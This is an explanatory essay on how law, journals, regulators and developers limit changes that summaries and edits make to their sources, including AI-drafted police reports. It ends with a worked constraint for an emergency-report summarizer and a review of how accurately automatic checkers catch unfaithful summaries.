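A summary doesn't have to repeat its source word for word, so evidence law controls summaries in other ways. The current Rule 1006 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as given in Counsel Stack's *Rule 1006*, lets a court admit a summary, chart or calculation to prove the content of voluminous records that can't conveniently be examined in court. The party offering it must make the originals or copies available to the other side at a reasonable time and place.

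In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Bray* (1998), for example, James Bray and Robert Owczarzak had embezzled about $52,000 while selling stamps at a post office in Bay City, Michigan. They lent each other stamps before audits to hide the shortages. A postal inspector, William Pollard, drew up four charts from the clerks' daily forms. Two showed that the pair's sales stayed level in 1993 and 1994 while their stamp orders rose. The other two showed that their replacements sold about as much without ordering more. The jury saw the charts but not the forms, which the appeals court estimated numbered at least 1,200.

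The court listed five conditions for a summary of this kind:

1. The records are so voluminous that the jury could not conveniently examine them in court.
2. The other side has had access to them.
3. The records would themselves be admissible.
4. The summary is accurate and does not mislead, and its author has not added conclusions through labels, captions or highlighting.
5. A witness who supervised its preparation introduces it.

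On accuracy, the court wrote that "nothing should be lost in the translation". That cannot be literally true, because Pollard's charts reduced two years of daily figures to quarterly ones. A more workable reading is that the summary must not lose anything that would change what it proves. Quarterly totals can leave out the figures for an ordinary day, but the loss would matter if they hid the fact that all of Bray's extra orders came in a single month.

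Bray complained that the charts compared two years of his own work with four months of his replacements', too short a period to show the effect of Christmas or of changes in postal rates. The court replied that the charts clearly marked the dates, so jurors could take the difference into account. This seems right when readers can see the limitation. A line in an AI summary such as "based on January to April only" would let readers make the same allowance.

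The ban on added conclusions can apply to single words. According to the Federal Bar Association (2010), a judge in *United States v. Babajian* ordered a party to remove "true" and "inflated" from a summary. A table headed "inflated invoices" could contain only correct numbers and still present the central accusation as fact. Checking an AI summary's figures against the source would miss this kind of addition.

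Access to the originals is the most useful of these conditions for AI, but only if somebody uses it. Bray claimed on appeal that he had received the forms too late. The court noted that he had turned down a chance to reopen the evidence and still did not say the charts were wrong. Charts are easy to check because anyone with the forms can add up the sales again. A summary of a thousand emails is harder to check, since ten people would write ten different summaries, and disagreeing with one would not prove it wrong.

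The condition about a witness is harder to meet. The Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, requires that whoever prepared a chart be available for cross-examination, along with all the documents used to prepare it. Bray's lawyer could ask Pollard why he had grouped the figures by quarter. A paralegal who asked a language model to summarize 1,200 documents could testify about the prompt and the settings, but not about why the summary left out the 700th document. The paralegal could ask the model for a reason, but its answer would be new text and might not describe how it had produced the summary. The dentist in *Swinton* was in much the same position when he had to explain another man's work in Photoshop.

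### Proof and illustration

The trial judge in *Bray* first told jurors that the charts were not "really substantial evidence", then changed his mind. Other courts had made the same mistake. Some courts also required the underlying records to be in evidence, while others refused to admit a summary because the records were in evidence. Amendments that took effect in December 2024 addressed this confusion by revising Rule 1006 and adding Rule 107 on illustrative aids, such as diagrams and slides. *Evidence* (Capra, Saltzburg and Arguello, 2023) reprints both rules with the drafting committee's notes.

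| | Summary under Rule 1006 | Illustrative aid under Rule 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To prove what the records contain | To help jurors understand evidence or argument |
| Is it evidence? | Yes, whether or not the records are also in evidence | No |
| Main requirement | The other side can examine the records | Its usefulness is not substantially outweighed by dangers such as misleading the jury |
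| Can jurors take it to the jury room? | Yes, like other exhibits | Only if all parties consent or the judge finds good cause |

A Rule 1006 summary must also pass the general balancing test for evidence, so a judge can exclude one that is inaccurate or argumentative. *How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts* (Glover, Patel and Yu, 2025) counted more than a dozen courts that had addressed Rule 107 in its first months. North Dakota adopted its own version in March 2026 (North Dakota Courts, *Rule 107. Illustrative Aids*, 2026). Parties still argue over particular summaries. In a brief to the Supreme Court, the Department of Justice (2026) addressed a challenge to an expert's PowerPoint presentation that summarized location data from a defendant's phone and Google account.

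The distinction is useful for AI summaries because it depends on how people will use the document. A summary that only helps a lawyer find the right documents in a file is an illustrative aid. If her client receives only the summary, it serves as proof, so it needs to be checked for accuracy and the client needs access to the file. Many summaries start as aids and become proof when somebody forwards them without the source. A developer who knows this can happen should presumably test summaries against the stricter standard for proof.

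### The rule of completeness

Access to the records does not help a jury that hears only part of a statement. *Evidentiary Irony and the Incomplete Rule of Completeness* (Capra and Richter, 2020) describes an officer who testifies that a murder defendant admitted buying the gun, but leaves out that the defendant said in the same statement that he had sold it months before the killing. The testimony is true, but jurors will assume the defendant admitted owning the gun at the time of the killing.

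If a party introduces part of a statement, Rule 106 lets the opponent require the introduction of any other part that "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time" (Counsel Stack, *Rule 106*). The opponent can make this correction immediately, because the rule's original drafters thought later corrections were often inadequate.

Until December 2023, the rule covered only written and recorded statements, and some courts let prosecutors block the missing part as hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. In those courts, a prosecutor could use half of a confession and keep out the half that explained it. The amended rule covers all statements, including unrecorded speech, and overrides a hearsay objection.

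Some judges had already reached this result without the rule. In *Rosenberg v. Wittenborn* (1960), a driver told a police officer that he had run a red light at about 30 miles per hour because his brakes had failed. The plaintiff introduced the driver's statements about the light and the speed but objected to the one about the brakes. A California appeals court held that fairness required the whole explanation.

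The rule applies only when the part already in evidence creates a false impression of the statement and the missing part would correct it. A suspect who denies a crime and later confesses cannot insist on including the denial just because it contradicts the confession. New York's proposed Field Code of 1850 went much further and allowed inquiry into "the whole on the same subject". Applying that standard to a summary would come close to requiring a copy of the source.

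Rule 106 therefore offers a good test for one kind of omission. "The bridge will reopen in October" gives a false impression of the news item without "if the state approves the funding," so a faithful summary has to include the condition. If the summary omits the cracked supports and says only that the council voted to close the bridge for repairs, the reader knows less than the item reported but has not been misled about the vote.

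A summary may still need to mention the cracks. A rule against distortion may be enough in a trial, because the other side can present its own evidence later. The reader of a summary often gets no second account, and there is no opponent who knows what is missing and has a reason to point it out.

### Police reports drafted by AI

Some police departments now use software that drafts a report from an officer's body-camera audio. The officer then reviews and finalizes the draft, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) explains. One such product is Draft One, from the body-camera maker Axon. Axon's chief executive has suggested that it could free up a quarter of an officer's time, according to Cushing, Maass and Masnick's *draft one*, a collection of Techdirt posts. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their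 reports* (2026) describes a small but growing number of users in Michigan.

In the best-known error, from Heber City, Utah, *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background during a police call, and the resulting report described the officer turning into a frog. A sergeant told FOX 13 News that the incident taught the department the importance of correcting such reports, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026). The software had attributed part of the recording to the wrong person rather than inventing the frog, since the film was audible in the recording.

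SmarterArticles contrasts the report about a frog, which no prosecutor would rely on, with a hypothetical error that would be much harder to notice, in which a suspect who reached "toward" his waistband becomes one who reached "into" it. Software that works only from audio has no direct evidence of either movement, so unless somebody described the movement aloud, the detail is a guess.

California's SB 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies when AI automatically drafts a report from body-camera or vehicle-camera recordings or from an officer's dictation, according to AW Attorneys' *SB 524*. Its main requirements are these:

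- Every page must name the AI program and state: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The wording comes from LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025).
- The officer must sign the report and verify that they have read it and that its facts are correct, as EFF's *Tell Governor Newsom* described the bill before it became law.
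- The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report, according to the California State Senate. The California Legislature defines a first draft as the initial text that AI alone produced.
- The department must keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage it drew on, according to AGORA's *California SB 524*.
- No draft counts as the officer's statement. Only the signed official report does, according to GovBuddy's *SB 524*.

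Most of these requirements concern the process. The exception is the officer's verification, which covers accuracy rather than faithfulness to the audio. This makes sense because the officer was there and may have to add what the microphone could not record.

The first draft is probably the most valuable of the records. Suppose the suspect reached "into" his waistband in the official report. If the word was "toward" in the first draft, the officer changed it, and a defense lawyer can ask why. If it was already "into" and nobody on the recording mentioned that detail, the software supplied it and the officer approved it. Without the draft, the lawyer could not tell these cases apart. The lawyer also needs the recording, so an audit trail that identifies the footage is of little use if the footage no longer exists.

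Other places are handling the same issue less formally. In November 2026, prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in written narratives (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*).

Evidence rules assume that a person can answer questions about a statement, and California's law preserves this by requiring an officer to adopt the text. The protection is weaker if the officer read the draft before trying to remember the event, since a fluent account may replace a hazy memory. But the officer at least saw what happened. A clerk who signs an AI summary of 1,200 forms that nobody has read can't tell a lawyer whether the summary is right.

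## Writing the constraint for an editor or a summarizer

Anyone who has to sign for an AI summary needs to know what the system may do to its source. A developer can settle this in writing by taking five steps in order:

1. Name the use, and what would mislead a reader in that use.
2. Fix what counts as the source.
3. Sort the foreseeable operations into allowed, allowed if marked, and forbidden.
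4. State a standard for everything else.
5. Specify what the system does when the source is insufficient.

Suppose an emergency office uses a language model to shorten incident reports to about 60 words. A duty officer reads the summaries and decides whether hospitals need extra staff and which roads ambulances can use. One report reads:

> Filed Wednesday, March 4, 2026, 12:40 a.m. Two coaches collided on the coast road about 5 miles north of Easton shortly after 10 p.m. yesterday. The crash injured 12 people on the first coach and 15 on the second, which was carrying pupils from a primary school. Police said the second driver may have fallen asleep. The road is closed but may reopen by 6 a.m. if engineers find no damage to the barrier.

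The Supreme Court adopted materiality as the test for altered quotations in *Masson*, and which changes are material depends on how the text will be used. If a summary of a crash understates the number of injured people, the duty officer may call in too few staff. The cause of the crash doesn't affect her decisions, but it would matter a great deal to an insurer reading the same summary. A ban on material changes therefore needs to name the reader and the decision the summary will inform.

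The constraint should also define what counts as the source. The date is in the report's header, so a system that receives only the body text can't work out what "yesterday" means. If a revised report arrives at 2 a.m. with 14 injured on the first coach instead of 12, the constraint has to specify which version to use. The user's request should not count as source text. If the officer types "summarize the report on the fatal crash", "fatal" could end up in the summary, although the report mentions no deaths.

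A developer can sort most operations with two questions. If everything in the output still follows from the source, the developer can allow the operation. If it doesn't, but a reader can see what the system added or removed, the developer can allow the operation with a mark. An operation that fails both tests belongs on the forbidden list.

The last step is meant to prevent guessing. The report on the coaches does not mention how badly anyone was hurt, so if the summary form has a box for "condition of the injured", the constraint has to supply an acceptable answer, such as "not stated".

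### Hard cases in text

The report never gives a total for the injured, but a summary may add 12 and 15 and state 27, because nobody can have been on both coaches. If police had instead counted 12 injured people at the scene and the ambulance service had taken 15 to hospital, the same people could be in both counts. The total could then be anywhere from 15 to 27, assuming both counts are complete. A rule can allow sums as long as the groups cannot overlap and the total keeps any qualification, so that "at least 12" plus 15 becomes "at least 27".

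Converting units can add false precision. If the source says "five miles north of Easton", then "8.05 kilometers" suggests that somebody measured the distance to the nearest ten meters, while "about 8 kilometers" stays as vague as the original. Rounding is riskier when the number is a limit. If a regulation bans fireworks within 10 miles (16.09 kilometers) of an airport and the summary gives 16 kilometers, a site 16.05 kilometers away is inside the real limit but outside the converted one. Keeping limits in the original unit, with the conversion in brackets, is safer. Currency conversion needs an exchange rate from outside the source, so the output should give the rate and its date.

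"Yesterday" in the report means Tuesday, March 3. A summarizer may substitute the date if the source shows when it was written, and often should, because "yesterday" will be wrong for someone who reads the summary on Thursday. Counting back from the computer's clock instead of the date in the report's header can give the wrong day. In a quotation, "yesterday" depends on when the person spoke. If a witness told police on Monday that the barrier broke "yesterday", she meant Sunday, whenever the report was filed.

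The constraint should, by default, forbid dropping hedges, conditions ("if engineers find no damage") and attributions ("police said"). Without the hedge, "The second driver fell asleep" is a claim that the police did not make. A few hedges are only polite or redundant. "It might be worth checking the barrier" is a polite request, and "may possibly" can lose a word without harm. Adding a hedge can also mislead, since "27 people were reportedly injured" suggests a doubt that is not in the report.

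Translation can change content as well as form, because languages differ in what they force a speaker to specify. The English phrase "the doctor" leaves the doctor's sex open, but a German translator usually has to choose between *Arzt* and *Ärztin*. Like an upscaler that must give every pixel a value, the translator has to supply a detail that the source lacks. A constraint can allow translation but require neutral wording or a note wherever the new language requires such a detail. A translated quotation should also be labeled as a translation, because the words are no longer the speaker's own.

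Background is the easiest case to decide. "The coast road is the only route to the ferry" may be true and useful to the duty officer, but it belongs in a separate note, like the traffic figure for the Mill Street bridge. Definitions are less risky because explaining what "triage" means adds no claim about the crash. A developer could allow definitions from an approved glossary without requiring them to be marked.

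### Hard cases in pictures

The same three groups work for images. The table assumes that viewers will use the picture as news or evidence.

| Operation | Allowed | Allowed if marked | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | Trimming an empty margin | Showing a detail, with the full frame available | Cutting out something that changes what seems to be happening |
| Color | A mild adjustment to the whole picture | Coloring a black-and-white photograph | Changing a color that bears on the question, such as a traffic light |
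| Object removal | Cleaning up specks from dust on the sensor | Visible redaction, such as a blurred face | Erasing an object and filling the gap |
| Upscaling | A fixed formula such as bicubic | A trained model, for illustration only | A trained model, where someone will identify a person, number or object from the result |

For object removal, a useful test is whether the thing was in front of the camera. A lamp post was part of the scene, unlike a dust speck on the sensor. Blurring a face also destroys information, but viewers can see the blur, just as readers can see "[...]" in a quotation. If software erases a bystander and paints in plausible pavement, viewers can't tell that anything is missing.

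The column an operation belongs in can depend on how the result is used. A hotel that removes a rubbish bin from a picture on its Christmas card misleads nobody, but an estate agent who removes a power line from a picture of a house probably misleads buyers. SWGDE's requirement to keep the original and document the steps is worth adopting for every column, because it lets a reviewer reverse a bad decision.

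### When a rule is worth writing

Developers who have sorted these operations still have to decide how many to cover with bright-line rules and how many to leave to a standard. In his classic economic analysis, *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by when their content is set. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards, when somebody applies it to what they did. Rules therefore usually take more work to create, and standards take more work to interpret and apply.

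A simple calculation shows when the extra drafting pays off. Let R and S be the costs of writing a rule and a standard, and r and s the costs of applying each of them once. The rule becomes cheaper after

n = (R − S) / (s − r)

applications. Suppose it takes 40 hours to write and test a rule on sums, and 2 hours to write the standard "totals must not mislead". A program applies the rule at almost no cost, while a reviewer needs 2 minutes per summary to apply the standard. The extra 38 hours are 2,280 minutes, so the rule pays for itself after 1,140 summaries. A busy system may produce that many in a morning. But for a problem that comes up twice a year, such as a limit given in nautical miles, the drafting would never pay off.

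If a language model reviewer applies the standard for a hundredth of the cost, the break-even point rises to 114,000 summaries. That is a reason to leave more to standards than lawmakers would, although the calculation leaves out the cost of mistakes, and the model may not apply the standard consistently.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with rules when they can easily find out in advance what the rules require. Something similar probably holds for a model. While writing, it can check whether "27" is the sum of two numbers in the source, but it can't check how a reviewer will later understand "material".

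Rules are usually criticized for covering too much or too little, and the ban on numbers that are not in the source does both. It rejects the correct total of 27 and accepts "12 people on the second coach". Kaplow treats this as a question of how detailed a command is, which is separate from whether lawmakers give it content in advance. A developer can add an exception for sums and require each number to refer to the same thing it counts in the source. The result is still a rule, but it is longer, and each added exception must be tested.

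### Bright lines in use

*The Journal of Cell Biology* (JCB) was early to adopt strict rules for digital images in scientific papers. Researchers may adjust brightness or contrast if they do it equally across the whole image. They may make some other corrections, such as adjusting only the pixels in a certain color range, if they disclose how they did it. They must not alter selected parts, for instance by brightening one cell or removing a blemish. These rules correspond closely to the three groups above.

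They also catch many harmless changes. AJE's *Publication ethics*, a guide from a company that sells editing services to researchers, reports that in the first two years, JCB's editors found that 25% of manuscripts contained figures manipulated in ways that could be construed as misconduct. Only 1% of cases were fraud, and most ended when the researchers supplied the original file.

This rule would be a poor way to detect fraud, but it works because the journal doesn't judge a paper on a violation alone. According to the Royal Society of Biology's *Focus on* guide to image manipulation, JCB revokes a paper's acceptance if four editors agree that the manipulation calls the paper's conclusions into question, whatever the researchers intended. The journal therefore uses a bright-line rule to identify papers that need attention, and a standard much like material change to decide what happens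 to them. Rockefeller University Press' *Editorial Policies* still require an image screening check for every accepted manuscript.

Such checks take little staff time if they come early. Another journal, *Molecular and Cellular Biology*, screened 83 accepted papers in two months and found image concerns in 12. *Analysis and correction of inappropriate image duplication* reports that each problematic paper took about 30 minutes of staff time before publication, compared with 6 hours after it. Most of the improper duplications the journal had found were mistakes in preparing figures, which is one more reason to ask for a correction before making an accusation.

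Screening cannot catch everything, because a researcher can also mislabel an unaltered photograph. Rossner claimed in *How to Guard Against Image Fraud* that JCB's process could have caught part of the fraud by the stem cell researcher Woo-Suk Hwang.

World Press Photo, which runs a leading contest for news photographs, has had trouble with rules that are both too strict and too lenient. Photographers may crop and tone their pictures within limits, but not add or remove content. In 2010 the contest disqualified a prizewinner for erasing a small part of someone's foot from the background. The rules allowed his other changes, which were to crop the frame drastically, convert it to black and white and darken the edges, even though these altered the viewer's impression far more than erasing the foot did.

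In 2015 the contest disqualified about a fifth of the entries in its penultimate round after experts compared them with the camera files. It also withdrew a first prize for a series about the Belgian city of Charleroi because the photographer had taken one of the pictures in Brussels. The fault was in the accompanying information, so comparing pixels would not have revealed it.

The third case involves scanners, which should not edit documents at all. In 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel found that some Xerox scanners were changing the numbers on documents. His first report, *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, led to a long dispute with the company. ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw* gives an example from a building plan, where the figure for one room changed from 21.11 to 14.13.

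The cause was a compression method called JBIG2. PDF Tools' *Is JBIG2 soon banned?* explains that the method stores one copy of a shape and reuses it wherever a similar shape occurs. If the setting for "similar" is too loose, the program may replace a 6 with a stored 8. The false digit is as sharp as the real ones, so nothing on the page looks wrong.

Xerox claimed that only the "normal" compression mode had the fault and that the other two were safe at 200 dots per inch or more. But Kriesel's *All three compression modes mangling numbers on Xerox WorkCentre 7545* describes altered numbers in "higher" mode at 300 dots per inch, and later in the third mode too. A customer who relied on a process rule such as "use only the higher setting" could have followed it exactly and still had wrong numbers.

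The number rule would not necessarily have helped either. JBIG2 reuses shapes from the same document, so a false number may also occur elsewhere on the page. A summarizer makes the same kind of mistake when it attributes the first coach's 12 injured to the second coach.

According to PDF Tools, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) revised its scanning guideline because of the problem but did not name JBIG2, although people often describe the German response as a ban on it. The guideline covers what the BSI calls replacement scanning, in which the scan replaces the paper. If the paper is then shredded, nobody can correct a false digit.

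Leaving out the format's name was sensible, because a ban on JBIG2 would also forbid its lossless mode, which cannot swap digits, and would miss any other format that used the same loose matching. A better rule would forbid replacing part of a page with something that only resembles it.

### The European Union's line

The European Union has drawn a legal line between minor and substantial changes in the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format. As the European Commission's *Article 50* page gives the current text, the duty does not apply to the extent that systems "perform an assistive function for standard editing". It also does not apply if they "do not substantially alter the input data provided by the deployer" or its "semantics". (A deployer is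 whoever uses the system professionally.)

The European Commission has tried to define the standard "substantially alter" in advance. Its non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating new content. An edit goes beyond this if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". This test is stricter than the one in *Masson* because it includes style, so a rewrite can keep every fact and still need a mark.

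The guidelines also list examples:

| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar and spelling | Summarizing a text |
| Translating a text | Paraphrasing that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Minor cropping, sharpening, lightening or darkening | Removing or inserting objects or people in a way that changes the meaning |
| Blurring faces, deleting backgrounds | Replacing a face |
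| Turning a black-and-white picture into a color one | Color changes extreme enough to alter the message |

The Commission's changes to this list during drafting show how much room the standard leaves for interpretation. The European Commission's *Draft guidelines for stakeholder consultation* (2026), published in May, treated translations, blurred faces, deleted backgrounds and colorized black-and-white pictures as needing a mark. By July 20 all four were exempt, although the wording of Article 50(2) had not changed. A provider applying the standard in good faith without the list could have decided either way.

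These lists are a poor guide to faithfulness, because they are meant to show where content came from. An excellent summary still needs a mark. A translation is exempt, although losing one "not" can reverse its meaning. Coloring an old photograph adds information the film never recorded, since a red coat and a green one can produce the same gray. The exempt edits also include "pixel filling" for "enhanced clarity", which might seem to cover an upscaler that invents a scar. The general test should exclude that case, but a developer who read only the examples could miss it.

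Software can detect the mark, but the mark does not show a reader whether the summary is right. Article 50(4) separately requires deployers to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the reviewer has to examine the substance, so a spelling check does not count. Article 50(2) also exempts systems that the law authorizes for investigating or prosecuting crimes, where a false detail could do the most damage.

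Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. Providers of older generative systems had until December 2 to start marking their output (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Companies can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The Commission published the final version on June 10 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026) and has since assessed it as adequate.

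### What developers tell their models

Some of the documents AI companies publish about how their models should behave also address changes that nobody requested. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models gives the example of a user who asks for help with the flow of an essay. The user probably doesn't want radical changes, so Claude would be interpreting the request too liberally if it made substantive edits to the content. In another example, Claude notices other bugs while fixing one in a program, and should point them out but not necessarily fix them.

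The second example suggests a good rule for editing text. If a model is shortening a paragraph and finds a date that looks wrong, it should leave the date unchanged and tell the writer. A silent correction might be right, but the writer wouldn't know the date had changed.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, tells models that act on a user's behalf to avoid side effects the user would not endorse, and to be open about those that occur. Changing a clause while fixing a contract's numbering would be one such side effect.

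Anthropic's document also lists selective emphasis and technically true statements as ways to deceive someone, which covers a summary that misleads by omission. But both documents are written for every kind of task, so whoever deploys the model has to decide whether it may replace 12 and 15 with their sum, 27.

### A sample constraint

Here is a complete constraint for the emergency office's summarizer:

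> 1. **Use.** The reader is a duty officer who decides, without seeing the full report, whether hospitals need extra staff and which roads ambulances can use. A change is material if it could alter either decision.
> 2. **Source.** The source is the latest version of the incident report, including its header. Earlier versions, the officer's request and general knowledge are not part of it.
> 3. **Allowed.** Leave out details, subject to items 5 to 7. Paraphrase. Add up groups that cannot overlap. Convert units, rounding to the precision of the original. Replace words like "yesterday" with dates worked out from the header.
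> 4. **Allowed if marked.** Put background on a separate line that begins "Not in the report:". Label translated quotations "translated".
> 5. **Forbidden.** Do not:
>    - give a number, name, date or place that is not in the source, unless item 3 or 4 allows it;
>    - attach a number to anything other than what it measures in the source;
>    - add or remove a hedge, condition, negation or attribution in a claim you keep;
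>    - put quotation marks around words that are not in the source, except in a labelled translation;
>    - state a cause that the source does not state.
> 6. **Required.** Give the location, the number of injured people, their condition, any group that may need special care, and the state of the roads.
> 7. **Everything else.** Every unmarked claim must follow from the source. The summary as a whole must not lead the officer to a decision that the full report would not support. This item applies even if the summary complies with items 3 to 6.
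> 8. **Insufficient source.** Do not guess. If the report lacks something item 6 requires, write "not stated". If two passages conflict, give both versions. If 60 words are too few, use more.
> 9. **Errors.** If something in the report looks wrong, keep it and add a line that begins "Check:".
> 10. **Record.** Link to the version of the report you used.

Item 7 can only add restrictions. If a reviewer could use it to excuse a breach of item 5, the rules would lose their main advantage, which is that a program can apply many of them without human review. Item 6 is needed because item 5 bans unsupported content but not omissions, so even a blank page would satisfy item 5.

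The first output to test is this one:

> Two coaches collided on the coast road about 8 km north of Easton shortly after 10 p.m. on Tuesday, March 3, injuring 27 people, 15 of them on a coach carrying primary school pupils. The condition of the injured was not stated. The road is closed but may reopen by 6 a.m. if engineers find no damage to the barrier.

The summary passes. The numbers 8, 27 and 3 are not in the report, but item 3 allows them. The summary leaves out the police's suspicion about the driver, which isn't relevant to either of the officer's decisions.

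The second output is shorter and reads better:

> A driver fell asleep and caused a coach crash on the coast road 8 km north of Easton on Tuesday night, injuring 27 people, 15 of them on a coach carrying primary school pupils. The condition of the injured was not stated. The road will reopen by 6 a.m.

This fails item 5 several times. The police said only that the driver *may* have fallen asleep, and the report doesn't state that this caused the crash. The summary also drops "about" from the distance. The worst error is the promise about the road, because the officer might plan the morning's ambulance routes around it. Rejecting the claim about the driver is safer because she may forward the summary to a journalist, though one could argue that this is too strict, since the claim wouldn't affect her own decisions.

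The third output is harder to judge:

> Two coaches collided on the coast road about 8 km north of Easton shortly after 10 p.m. on Tuesday, March 3, injuring 27 people, including children. The condition of the injured was not stated. The road is closed but may reopen by 6 a.m. if engineers find no damage to the barrier.

According to the report, 15 of the injured were on a coach carrying primary school pupils, but it does not state that any of the 15 were children. They could all have been teachers, parents and the driver. One reviewer would fail the summary under item 7, because "including children" may not be true. Another would pass it, because almost any reader of the report would draw the same conclusion, and an officer who didn't know about the school might not ask for pediatric staff.

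The first reviewer is right about the wording, and the summary fails under this constraint. But the second is right about the risk, because deleting "including children" would make the summary worse. Item 6 requires it to mention any group that may need special care. The summary could instead use the first output's wording, "15 of them on a coach carrying primary school pupils", which gives the officer the same warning without the guess. If reviewers keep disagreeing over such cases, the office can make it a rule to describe the people involved only as the report describes them.

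## Testing summaries for added, altered and missing content

The constraint for the emergency office sets out what a summarizer may do to an incident report. To learn how often the model complies, a tester has to compare its summaries with the reports. One grade for a whole summary would not show what went wrong or how much it matters, so testers often check claims one by one. Suppose the model returns this summary of the report on the two coaches:

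> Two coaches collided on the coast road north of Easton on Tuesday night, injuring 15 people on the first and 12 on the second. Ambulances took the injured to Easton Hospital. The road is closed and should reopen by 6 a.m.

A full check has six steps:

1. Split the summary into claims.
2. Find the passage in the source that bears on each claim.
3. Decide whether the source entails the claim.
4. Rate how much each failure matters to the reader.
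5. Start again from the source and list what the summary left out.
6. Read the summary as a whole, looking for overstatement and for false impressions that no single claim creates.

The first four steps give this result:

| Claim | Passage in the report | Verdict | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coaches collided on the coast road north of Easton | "about 5 miles north of Easton" | Entailed | |
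| The collision happened on Tuesday night | "shortly after 10 p.m. yesterday", filed on Wednesday | Entailed | |
| The crash injured 15 people on the first coach | "12 people on the first coach" | Contradicted | Low, since the total is still 27 |
| The crash injured 12 people on the second coach | "15 on the second" | Contradicted | Medium, since this coach carried the pupils |
| Ambulances took the injured to Easton Hospital | None | Fabricated | High, since other hospitals may not prepare |
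| The road is closed | "The road is closed" | Entailed | |
| The road should reopen by 6 a.m. | "may reopen by 6 a.m. if engineers find no damage" | Not entailed | High, since ambulances may need another route |

Only three of the seven claims follow from the report. The fifth step also shows that the summary omits the primary school pupils and the words "not stated", which the constraint requires for the condition of the injured.

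Splitting text into claims can introduce errors. "The road may reopen by 6 a.m. if engineers find no damage" is a single claim, and splitting it in two produces "engineers find no damage", which nobody said. Other errors are in how the claims are connected, like the false reason for the clean-up on Everest.

Ding and colleagues say that finding the relevant source passage takes the most time, and they gave their annotators a tool that highlights the likely evidence for each summary sentence. Such a tool helps most when the source supports the sentence. If a summary mentions a hospital and the source report doesn't, the tool will still highlight something, and the annotator has to read the rest of the report to be sure that the claim was invented.

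Severity should depend on whether the error could alter staffing or routes, which is how the constraint defines a material change here. Reporting the number of failures at each severity level is safer than averaging them. An average that treats all failed claims alike could rank a summary with two slightly wrong times below one with a single error that sends an ambulance down a closed road.

### What each kind of checker misses

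Exact matching takes the least computation of any check, so it can run on every summary. A program extracts every number, name and quotation from the summary and looks for each in the source, after converting "twelve" to 12, for example. In the example report, it would catch "Easton Hospital" but miss the swapped casualty figures and the promise about the road, because 15, 12 and 6 all occur in the report. It can confirm a quotation's wording but not its context, which was the problem with "he had the wrong man" in *Masson*.

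Entailment models handle paraphrase better. They are trained on pairs of texts labeled as entailed, contradicted or neither, and then estimate which label fits a new pair. FactCC (2020), an early entailment model for summaries, was trained on data made by introducing errors into true sentences, for instance by swapping a name or inserting a "not". The usual training pairs are short, while a source may run to several pages. SummaC (2022) addressed this mismatch. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes its remedy as reducing the inputs to sentences. SummaC scores each summary sentence against each source sentence and looks for the best match.

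Checking each claim against a single passage works badly when the claim depends on two. For example, verifying "The collision happened on Tuesday night" requires combining "yesterday" in the text with the date in the header.

FActScore (2023) checks single facts rather than whole sentences and reports the share that a reference supports. It was tested on biographies that models wrote from memory, with Wikipedia as the reference, so the published scores measure accuracy, not faithfulness to a source. The same method can be used on summaries. MiniCheck (2024) trained a small model on synthetic examples that often required several sentences of evidence, and the model checked claims nearly as well as GPT-4 at a tiny fraction of the cost.

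The newer approach is to give a large language model the source, the claim and a definition, and ask for a verdict. Ding and colleagues tested both kinds of checker on their summary sentences, after removing those that fell in the gray zone:

| Checker | Unfaithful sentences caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck 7B | 26% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 70% |
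| GPT-5 with relevant web pages | 72% | 75% |

GPT-5 did clearly better than the small model, but it still missed more than a quarter of the unfaithful sentences, even though the test left out the hardest ones. DeepSeek-V3 flagged few sentences as unfaithful but was usually right when it did. When the researchers did include sentences that depend on outside knowledge, the language models classed most of them as faithful, perhaps because a model that has learned what a green jacket means misses that the article never explains it.

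The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the model. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, compared automatic judges with human ratings of 320 long responses, 68 of which contained something the source did not support. They tried an older prompt and a slightly modified one. The percentages they published for GPT-5 work out to these counts:

| | Older prompt | Modified prompt |
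|---|---|---|
| Unsupported responses caught, out of 68 | 19 | 46 |
| Sound responses wrongly flagged, out of 252 | 18 | 69 |
| Overall accuracy | 79% | 72% |

The modified prompt caught more than twice as many unsound responses, but its accuracy was lower. A judge that approved everything would also have been 79% accurate, because most of the responses were sound. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a judge, and Cheng and colleagues used a measure that gives sound and unsound responses equal weight.

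They also used two judges from different companies, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, because models tend to favor their own outputs. Averaging two judges reduces that bias, but not the errors that both make.

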